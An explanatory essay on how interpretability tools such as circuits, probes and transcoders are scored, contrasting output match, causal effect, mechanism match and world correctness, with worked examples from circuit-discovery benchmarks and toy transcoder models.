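# Scoring interpretability tools against model outputs versus against the world

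## What can an interpretability tool be scored against?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following handwritten rules. It turns an input, such as an X-ray or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input. The network's weights, the numbers that determine how one layer feeds the next, stay fixed after training. Someone can inspect every weight and activation and still not know why the network, also called a model, gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by extracting something from the network and proposing it as an account of how the network works. Because such an account may be wrong, they also score it, but they differ in what they score it against.

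### The tools, and two kinds of experiment

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. One much-studied circuit in a small language model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference version of this circuit with 963 connections.

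A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a model's activations, such as whether the input sentence is true. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, under a constraint that keeps most of the transcoder's internal units at zero on any given input. This gives a person some chance of working out what each active unit represents. Researchers then read those units as a proxy for the model itself, a practice that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes as dominant.

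An attribution divides credit for an output among parts of the input, such as words or pixels, or among the training examples. An edit changes the weights, or sometimes the activations, to try to change one fact or behavior without affecting anything else.

The experiments people run on all of these are ablation and activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's signal with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input, and the choice can change the result a good deal. Activation patching copies a signal from one run into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a procedure with three runs. The first, the clean run, uses the original prompt and stores all the activations. The second uses an altered prompt that leads the model to a different answer. The third repeats the second but replaces one activation with its stored value from the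 clean run. If the original answer comes back, that signal carried something the answer depends on.

### Four yardsticks

Output match is how closely an extracted account reproduces the model's own outputs, mistakes included. Researchers measure it by running the extracted circuit or copy on fresh inputs and counting how often its outputs match the model's. Causal effect is how much the model's behaviour changes when someone alters a named part, and an account scores well if it predicts that change. Mechanism match is whether the steps in the account are the steps the model carries out. World correctness is whether a tool's readout agrees with facts outside the model, such as whether a statement is true.

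These yardsticks have different requirements. Output match needs no answer key beyond the model itself, which probably explains much of its popularity. Causal effect needs access to the model's insides, and world correctness needs facts from outside the model. Mechanism match is difficult because nobody knows the steps an ordinary trained network follows, and if they were known, there would be little need for the tool. Researchers get around this with planted ground truth, which means deliberately putting a mechanism, a fact or a fault into a model and checking whether the tool finds it. Geng and colleagues use ten tasks of this kind alongside four in ordinary language models.

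A paper can easily switch from scoring against the model's outputs to scoring against the world without renaming its metric. Geng and colleagues measure what they call the held-out behaviour of a circuit, which on nearly every task means agreement with the full model's answers, including the wrong ones. But on a task where the model completes a range of years, a circuit passes if it predicts a year later than the starting year, whatever the full model would have predicted. They disclose this in a footnote, and it does no obvious harm to their results, but a reader who skipped the footnote would assume the scores measure the same thing on every task.

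The word "correct" is ambiguous in the same way, because an account of a model can be correct about the model or about the world. If a developer reports in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) that a tool is "95% correct", the figure could mean either.

### Right about the model, wrong about the disease

A medical example shows how far a model's outputs can diverge from the facts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, following the recipe of several published systems. Their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from various websites, while their more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources was therefore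 perfectly correlated with the diagnosis. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, attributions that highlight the influential parts of an image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, the edges of the image, and the shoulders. The researchers then intervened on the images. Swapping the letter markers between a positive and a negative image changed the prediction more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top border of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks were using the position of the patient's body.

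The explanation "this network relies on how the patient was positioned" is right about the model, and the collarbone experiment supports it when the measure is causal effect. The model is wrong about the disease, because posture is not a symptom of COVID-19. Marking the explanation down because radiologists do not diagnose infections from collarbones would discard the most useful finding in the study. The explanation is still incomplete, because DeGrave and colleagues attribute a minority of the performance to genuine signs of disease. Mechanism match also remains an open question, because shifting a collarbone does not reveal the steps by which the network turns posture into a score.

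Testing on new hospitals would not necessarily have exposed the fault, since positive and negative images in the Spanish data showed the same difference in positioning. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider the extreme case, in which posture goes along with the disease in every group of patients that anyone can collect. A model that detects the disease and a model that detects the posture then make identical predictions on all the available data, so collecting more predictions cannot tell them apart. A sick patient whom the staff positioned like a healthy person would distinguish the two models, but by assumption nobody ever finds one. Researchers therefore have to create the case, by editing an image or by finding a ward that positions everybody alike. Both methods require knowledge of the disease or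 the hospital that is not in the model.

From this, Oh and Jin draw the general conclusion that an accurate model and an accurate explanation of the model do not together give knowledge of how the disease works. Improving either one does not help, because neither is scored against how the disease works. Some philosophers would reply that reliable tracking is enough for justification. Oh and Jin accept that for predictions but reject it for claims about mechanism. This seems right to me only in the narrow form they give it, as a claim about what the two scores support on their own. They allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis for doctors to test.

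### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers usually praise an explanation by calling it "faithful", but the word can refer to different standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, which is output match. It has explanatory faithfulness if its step-by-step account fits the model's internal steps, which is mechanism match. In their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness, *x*ᵢ is the model's activations at layer *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the intermediate state that the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches *x*ᵢ at every layer.

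*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures for putting a list in order, as an example of different algorithms that implement the same input-output rule. If a program runs Quicksort and someone explains it as Mergesort, the explanation predicts every output correctly but misdescribes how the program produces them.

"Closely" in the formal definition needs a measure of distance and a tolerance, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that both depend on what the explanation is for. The definition suits a circuit or a chain of transcoders better than a heat-map over words, which has no intermediate states to compare.

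An older distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, which is again mechanism match. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached that prediction. The judge might be better off with no explanation.

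Plausible explanations can help users even when they are not faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve, although every highlight is false as a claim about the model's reasoning. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human answer keys to test faithfulness. A wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one, and scoring against an answer key rewards an explanation for resembling what the model should have done.

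They also point out that many published tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, matching outputs would imply matching mechanisms, but the sorting example is a counterexample. The assumption still holds in one direction, so if a complete account of a model gives different outputs from the model, some step in the account must be wrong.

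Tests of faithfulness can conflict even when the word is used narrowly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three accepted tests for attributions and prove that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test deletes the words an explanation picks out and gives a higher score when the model's confidence drops more. Another keeps only those words and gives a higher score when confidence drops less. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", either word alone may be enough to sustain a positive verdict, so deleting just one changes almost nothing. An explanation that names only one of them then does well on the second test and badly on the first. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such disagreements to choices that the general demand for faithfulness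 leaves open, rather than to measurement error, and argue that whoever picks a test has to justify those choices by the intended use.

### Agreement and accuracy: a worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Tool A, a simplified copy of the model, gives the same answer as the model on 95 of the 100 questions. Tool B, a probe, gives the true answer on 90. Tool A's score measures output match and Tool B's measures world correctness, so the higher score doesn't show that Tool A is better.

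With only two possible answers, whether a tool agrees with the model fixes whether the tool is right, once we know whether the model was:

| | On the 80 the model gets right | On the 20 the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool agrees with the model | tool is right | tool is wrong |
| Tool disagrees with the model | tool is wrong | tool is right |

Let *u* be the number of the 80 on which a tool is right, and *v* the number of the 20 on which it is right. Then:

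- world correctness = *u* + *v*
- output match = *u* + (20 − *v*)

For Tool A, *u* + 20 − *v* = 95, so *u* = 75 + *v*. Since *u* cannot exceed 80, *v* lies between 0 and 5, and Tool A is right on 75 + 2*v* questions, or between 75 and 85. If it is right on 75, it repeats all of the model's mistakes and makes five more, and if it is right on 85, it corrects five of the model's mistakes and makes no new ones.

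For Tool B, *u* + *v* = 90, so *v* is between 10 and 20, and the tool's agreement with the model, 110 − 2*v*, is between 70 and 90. If agreement is 90, the tool repeats ten of the model's mistakes, but if it is 70, the tool repeats none of them and makes ten mistakes where the model was right.

The general rule does not depend on these numbers. A tool gains on the model only where the tool is right and the model wrong, and loses only where the model is right and the tool wrong:

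accuracy of tool − accuracy of model = P(tool right, model wrong) − P(model right, tool wrong)

Two systems' accuracies differ by at most the rate at which the systems disagree. The difference in accuracy is the share of questions only the first system gets right minus the share only the second gets right. The systems disagree on all of these questions, so the two shares add up to at most the rate of disagreement, and their difference cannot be larger than their sum. The bound also holds for questions with many possible answers, but it is looser there because both systems can be wrong in different ways.

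In the other direction, Geirhos and colleagues show that if two systems have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong lies between |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1| and 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂|. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 give bounds of 0.7 and 0.9, as with Tool B.

The table also shows that output match and world correctness can differ only on the 20 questions the model gets wrong. On the other 80, a tool agrees with the model exactly when it is right. A test set made up only of questions the model gets right therefore can't be used to distinguish the two scores, and if the model is right 99% of the time, only one question in a hundred can separate them. The model's errors are less useful for testing mechanism match. A copy that repeats the model's mistakes has passed a harder test than one that repeats only its correct answers, but it may still reach those mistakes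 by different steps.

When it was popular to turn neural networks into lists of if-then rules, researchers graded the rules on both fidelity (matching the network's outputs) and accuracy (being correct about the world). Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that these goals conflict whenever the network is wrong, because the rules must either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. Zhou recommended ignoring fidelity when the goal is a readable system to replace the network, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, adds that for the second purpose a copy more accurate than the original is a bad result, since it can hide the original's limitations.

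Gaps of this sort also appear in real data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit. Against the actual costs, the formula scored 0.67, the network 0.87, and an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs 0.78. It is not so surprising that the formula did worse than the ordinary linear model, because fitting directly to the costs picks the linear formula that suits them best, at least on the training data. The size of the difference is more striking, though it comes from a single dataset.

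The bound on accuracies holds only if both systems face the same fixed set of questions. A system that acts, such as a driving program, changes its next input with every move. In an experiment Bewley reports with decision trees that copied driving programs, the largest trees matched more than 99.9% of the original's actions on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A rare wrong turn puts the car somewhere the original never went, so a 0.1% rate of disagreement doesn't limit how differently the two drives can end.

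## How is a match with the model's outputs measured, and how far can the score be trusted?

The decision trees in Bewley's experiment were complete programs that could run by themselves. A circuit can't, because it is part of a larger network and takes input from the rest of it. To score a circuit, researchers therefore run the whole model and ablate everything outside the circuit:

1. Run the intact model on a prompt and record its output.
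2. Run it again on the same prompt. The circuit's components compute as usual, but a replacement takes the place of every signal from outside the circuit.
3. Compare the two outputs, and average the result over many prompts.

When the replacements come from another prompt, researchers call that prompt the donor and the method resampling. In the task with Mary and John, known as indirect object identification (IOI), the donor is usually the same kind of sentence with three different names. Its signals carry information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice. Transcoders match outputs differently because they imitate a layer instead of isolating part of the model.

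### From two outputs to one number

A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest comparison uses only two words. On the IOI prompt, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary", the right answer, minus the logit of "John". Researchers often report how much of the full model's logit difference the circuit recovers:

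recovery = (circuit − fully ablated model) / (full model − fully ablated model)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, and 3.3 with only the circuit intact. Recovery is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 80%. This is a share of the logit gap, not a share of answers. A circuit with 20% recovery would have a logit difference of 1.2 and still choose "Mary".

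KL divergence compares the two outputs over all possible words. If the model gives word *w* the probability *p*(*w*) and the circuit gives it *q*(*w*), then

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible words, the full model above would give "Mary" a probability of 98.2% and the circuit would give it 96.4%, for a KL divergence of 0.0055. Unlike the logit difference, the KL divergence can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

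### Scores above 100%

If the circuit's logit difference were 4.7, its recovery would be 120%, meaning it would favour the right name more strongly than the model does. It would be better at the task, but as far from matching the model as the circuit that scored 80%. KL divergence is positive in both cases (0.0035 for the circuit at 4.7).

A circuit can outdo the full model because some of the model's components work against the right answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes examples in GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers have studied IOI most. Some of its attention heads, which carry information between words, lower the logits of names in the sentence. A circuit that leaves out such components can easily have a recovery above 100%, and one automatically found circuit in the paper's tests reached 149%.

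Whether overshooting counts as success depends on the purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, therefore use two summary scores. Both take the recovery *f*(*k*) of circuits that keep a proportion *k* of the model's connections, for *k* from 0.1% up to the whole model:

- CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*, the area under the recovery curve, where higher is better
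- CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, the area between the curve and 100%, where zero is best

Only CMD measures a match with the model, and even CMD covers only how strongly the model prefers the right answer. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists CPR values as high as 3.20 in a public competition on the benchmark. The strongest entry on CPR combined four existing methods, while the strongest on CMD discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts.

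The gap has widened in newer results. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared their method with a rival on twelve combinations of model and task. The rival had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its 1 − CMD, summed over the twelve, was 1.0, compared with 9.1 for their method. A paper that reports only one of these scores can therefore omit an important part of the result. For instance, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD for its method, which comes first on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1.

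CPR and CMD also give the same weight to circuits with 1% and with 50% of the connections, although only the small ones help a human reader much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show two recovery curves from one task. The first rises with the smallest circuits, while the second stays at zero until about 1% of the model and then overshoots. The second does better on both CPR and CMD, but the first does better when small circuits get more weight.

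### The right answer and the model's answer

Because the logit difference depends on the right answer, a circuit can have a high average recovery and still miss the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues checked this by splitting the test prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the published, hand-found circuit had a recovery of 95.6% and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Because errors are so rare, overall agreement still comes to almost 99%.

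The published circuit and three found automatically all kept 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The three automatic searches had used KL divergence from the model, with no reference to the right answer, so changing the formula is not enough, because rare errors contribute little to any kind of average. When Zhang and colleagues made errors count for half of the total in one search method, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

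Part of the gap may arise because errors are close calls, where a slight disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors only with equally close correct answers, several gaps on school science questions shrank, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit. The pattern also has exceptions, such as a circuit for completing Python documentation that reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

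Zhang and colleagues added attention heads at particular word positions to the published IOI circuit, under 63 rules, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised error agreement to 41.3% at best. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with its counterpart from a sentence about a snack, the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. So the object John gives affects the model's choice of who receives it, even though the object is irrelevant to the task, and the published account omits this effect.

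### The choice of ablation

A circuit's score depends partly on how the signals around it are ablated, or replaced. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used quite the same ablation method. They then rescored the published IOI circuit, whose discoverers had reported a recovery of 87%. The original test replaced whole components with averages at specified word positions. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every word position.

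The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after calculating percentages. This version of the score leaves out the ablated baseline. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Some individual IOI prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore include individual scores far above and far below 100%.

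Miller and colleagues don't treat all of this as measurement error. Their best example is a tiny network compiled from a handwritten program, so its workings are known. At each position in a text, the program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection matters only because it carries the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces that signal with an identical one, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the signal and makes the connection seem essential. Three search methods that used resampling had appeared to fail on this network because the answer key was based on zero ablation. When the key was based on resampling instead, versions of all three that scored individual connections found the circuit perfectly.

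Miller and colleagues conclude from this that the ablation partly defines the task. A circuit that chooses the right name, given that a name is due, differs from one that also detects that a name is due. This is a convincing reason for zero ablation and resampling to give different scores, but it doesn't justify a score that depends on the order of averaging.

### When a higher score goes to a worse circuit

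A sensitive score might still put circuits in the right order. Geng and colleagues tested this on the fourteen tasks mentioned earlier, using only pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither could win by keeping more of the model. Each circuit received two scores:

- *F*, the validation score, is the negative of the average KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, under whichever ablation is being tested.
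- *Q*, the held-out score, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling with three donors per prompt.

Greater-Than, the task with the range of years, is the exception because its *Q* measures correct completions. *F* misranks circuits B and W if B has the higher *Q* but W has the higher *F*.

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components of a known circuit with components from outside it. Under resampling, *F* misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of these edited circuits on the four tasks in ordinary language models. On Greater-Than, switching *F* from resampling to zero ablation raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. The circuits that zero ablation wrongly favoured had a *Q* 25.5 percentage points lower, on average, than the circuits they were paired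 with, so these were not near-ties.

The other experiment used circuits from four automatic search methods. ACDC removes connections one by one and accepts each removal that barely changes the output. EAP uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and EAP-IG refines this estimate with gradients taken at several points between two inputs. Edge-SP trains a mask that switches connections off. On the same four tasks, *F* under resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Scores based on logit or probability differences performed about as badly.

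In these last comparisons, the wrongly favoured circuit's *Q* was on average only 0.9 to 2.0 points lower. With 100 prompts and three donors, a single answer is worth a third of a point on most of the tasks, and Geng and colleagues counted every reversal, however small. Some disagreement is also to be expected because KL divergence reflects confidence, while *Q* depends only on the top answer. The reversal rates of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore look like a failure to make fine distinctions among similar circuits, which is much less serious than the zero-ablation failure on Greater-Than.

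Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still receive the replacement signals, so they compute on inputs they would not get in normal use, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test the idea, the researchers picked 100 pairs that *F* misranked on both sets of prompts and that differed in *Q* by at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the model's original signals around them, trying up to fifty selections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore signals to about 5% of the components that had lost them. This is good evidence that the replacement signals contribute to misranking, but it doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may give a circuit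 information that it could not compute itself.

One acknowledged limit of the study is that *Q* is itself output match on every task except Greater-Than, so the experiments show two output-based scores disagreeing and do not test mechanism match directly. The resampling that *Q* relies on also distorts the context, so the "better" circuit in a pair is the one that does better under that particular distortion.

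The score for the published Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, depends heavily on how the circuit is tested. Geng and colleagues tested a version made up of 24 connections, which agreed with the model on only 34% of answers. Zhang and colleagues instead kept eight whole attention heads, which agreed with the model on between 47% and 82% of the prompts the model got right, depending on the ablation. The 34% is therefore partly a result of the test, but even 82% is lower than one would hope for from a circuit that is supposed to explain the behaviour.

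### Testing against a planted circuit

Researchers can check a tool against circuits planted in a network instead of comparing one output score with another. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small networks with known circuits. They assigned each step of a known program to a component of a new network. During training, they swapped internal signals between two inputs in both the program and the network, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. They also swapped signals in the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output, because without this second penalty those components still influenced the answers.

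Researchers can then score a search method on how well it finds the right connections. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the planted circuit above a random connection from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC tests whether the method finds where the computation happens, which is an important part of mechanism match, but not whether anyone has understood what each component does.

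Recent results on these networks are good. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on known circuits. It predicted the circuits of 16 unseen cases with a median AUROC of 0.946, and a second method, adapted from another field, reached 0.950. They point out that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real language models, so nobody can run the same test on those models.

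MIB includes a planted IOI circuit, which allows a comparison with output match on the same task. The figures below are from Mueller and colleagues:

| Search method | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (0 is best) | AUROC on the planted IOI circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG (activations version) | 0.03 | 0.81 |

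Exact patching has the best output match in the table but does worse than random at finding the planted circuit. However, the two columns come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. EAP-IG does well on both measures, so they don't have to conflict.

In Geng and colleagues' data for a single network, trained on one InterpBench task, the planted circuit agreed with the model on 97.8% of answers, while thirty different circuits from EAP-IG, all of the same size, averaged 100%. All thirty matched the model's outputs more often than the planted circuit did, so none of them can be that circuit. They may still contain its essential parts. Geng and colleagues had to expand the planted circuit from 14 connections to 177 to run it in their test, so circuits could differ in many connections that hardly matter.

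Each network in InterpBench is tiny and implements a single algorithm. Gupta and colleagues still regard the benchmark as a minimum standard, arguing that a method that fails on it will not succeed on large models. That is doubtful for gradient-based methods, because the training procedure left these networks with unusually small gradients. Gupta and colleagues also found that components outside the planted circuits affect the output under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. This may be why, on one task, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of Geng and colleagues' comparisons between the planted circuit and edited versions of it, with an average loss of 61 points of agreement.

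### What output scores are good for

A score like KL divergence needs no answer key and takes little compute, since each test requires little more than running the model again. A control is also easy to add. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scores better than all 100. This is a weak test, but it rules out the possibility that any small piece of the model would have done as well.

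The number of prompts matters because a circuit can match the model's output on a single input while computing something quite different, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports output recovery separately from overlap in components and from usefulness in applications, because the three need not agree.

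An output score is most useful for refuting an account, since a complete account must give the same outputs as the model. Context distortion weakens this argument, because the replacement signals could make a correct circuit fail. In Geng and colleagues' results, however, the ten planted circuits agreed with their models on 97.3% to 100% of answers under resampling, so correct circuits pass the test at least in these small networks. A poor score under resampling is therefore real evidence against a circuit, and much stronger evidence than a poor score under zero ablation alone. A refutation can also help improve an account, as when the IOI circuit's failure on the model's errors led Zhang and colleagues to heads that the original account had left out.

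## Can a copy match the model's outputs and work differently inside?

A circuit consists of the model's own components, but a transcoder has its own weights, so it could reproduce a layer's outputs using different computations.

### What the training rewards

Suppose a layer turns an input *x* into an output *y*. The transcoder turns the same *x* into a list of unit activations *z*, most of them zero, and then turns *z* into a prediction *ŷ*. In the standard version, training adjusts the transcoder's weights to minimise the average, over many inputs, of

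loss = ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term, the reconstruction error, measures how closely the transcoder's output matches that of a single layer. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the activations of the transcoder's units, and λ sets its weight. Other versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of units to be active.

This formula doesn't include the layer's own neurons. Two transcoders with identical outputs have the same reconstruction error, so the penalty favours the one with less activity, even if the other follows the layer's real steps. Mechanism match can still arise as a by-product, and *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a reason to expect some of it. Researchers replace a model one layer at a time, so the copy has to match the model's outputs at every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must hold the same list in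 memory after every step are probably the same program. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean mechanism match, and its toy model shows how this can fail even within one layer.

### A memory that the model lacks

Olah's model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number, built on the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

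|*x*ᵢ| = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

The training data consists of lists in which each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learns almost exactly these two units for each number.

Olah then made one list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), turn up repeatedly, in 5% of the data. The new transcoder contained an extra unit that responds to *p* and outputs *p*:

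*p* × ReLU(*k*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − *b*)

If *k* = 1 and *b* = 2, the three numbers add up to 3 on *p*, the ReLU gives 1, and the unit outputs *p*, which is the right answer. If only one of the three numbers is nonzero, the sum is at most 1 and the unit stays at zero. The model has nothing like this unit and processes *p* the same way as any other list.

The sparsity penalty explains why the unit forms. The model's own method needs three active units on *p*, whereas the memorising unit can produce the output alone, provided the ordinary units for the first three numbers stay inactive. Olah found that those units had shifted so as not to respond to *p*. For example, suppose the unit for *x*₁ now computes ReLU(*x*₁ − ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₃). It is zero on *p*, and it is correct for positive *x*₁ whenever *x*₂ and *x*₃ are zero. But on the list (0.8, 0.6, 0, …) it gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. If such combinations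 are rare in the data, the mistake barely raises the average error.

Memorising units of this kind need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty. In Olah's experiments, the product of the two determined whether the units appeared. Real models also memorise some of their training data, so a memorising unit in a transcoder may accurately reflect the model. Olah could call the one in his experiments false only because he knew the model's mechanism.

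### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The model and the memorising copy give the same outputs at *p* but respond differently to small changes around it. If *x*₁ rises from 1 to 1.01, only the first output of the model rises, while all three outputs of the copy rise by 0.01 because the memorising unit responds to the sum. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of input and output.

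Olah therefore adds a third term to the loss, which penalises the squared difference between the model's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah compares them along random directions, which gives the same result on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorising unit, but the units for the first three numbers were still slightly off.

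There is good reason to expect matching Jacobians to work on a single ReLU layer, where the Jacobian is a sum of contributions from the active neurons, each the product of a neuron's input and output weights. But it only extends the output match to inputs very close to those in the data, so it can't distinguish mechanisms that also agree on those nearby inputs.

Olah also describes a way for training to satisfy the new term without improving the mechanism. A unit with large weights and a strongly negative bias (the constant added before the ReLU) can have a steep slope while hardly being active, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. A penalty closer to a count of active units discourages this. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in a real model, which probably stores several features in overlapping sets of neurons (superposition).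 A feature spread over ten neurons would then contribute one large effect to the Jacobian and nine small ones that belong to whatever else those neurons represent. Olah presents all of this as preliminary, and the evidence comes only from the toy model.

### Two steps collapsed into one

A cross-layer transcoder can learn to differ from the model in more ways. Its units read from one layer but can contribute to the predicted outputs of every later layer, using a separate set of output weights (a decoder) for each. Researchers introduced the design to shorten circuits, which become long and repetitive when similar features appear in successive layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the design can also remove steps that the model takes.

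The test model has two layers with hand-set weights and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. Each of the four neurons in the first layer detects one way for a pair to differ. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron, which adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

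With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without activating any unit in the second layer. Eight units in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four detected the four input combinations that make the whole expression true and wrote the final answer directly. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also reconstructed the outputs perfectly but kept the two steps, because their first-layer units cannot write to the second layer's output.

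Training favors the shortcut because it incurs a smaller penalty. Following the model's second step takes another active unit, which raises the penalty. Giving an already active unit one more decoder adds nothing if the penalty counts only active units. Some versions of the penalty also depend on the size of the decoders, but they measure all of a unit's decoders as one long vector, so sixteen decoders of length 1 count as √16 = 4, not 16. The researchers propose penalizing each decoder separately, which they had not tried. A reader who had experimented with this on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how activity was spread over the layers.

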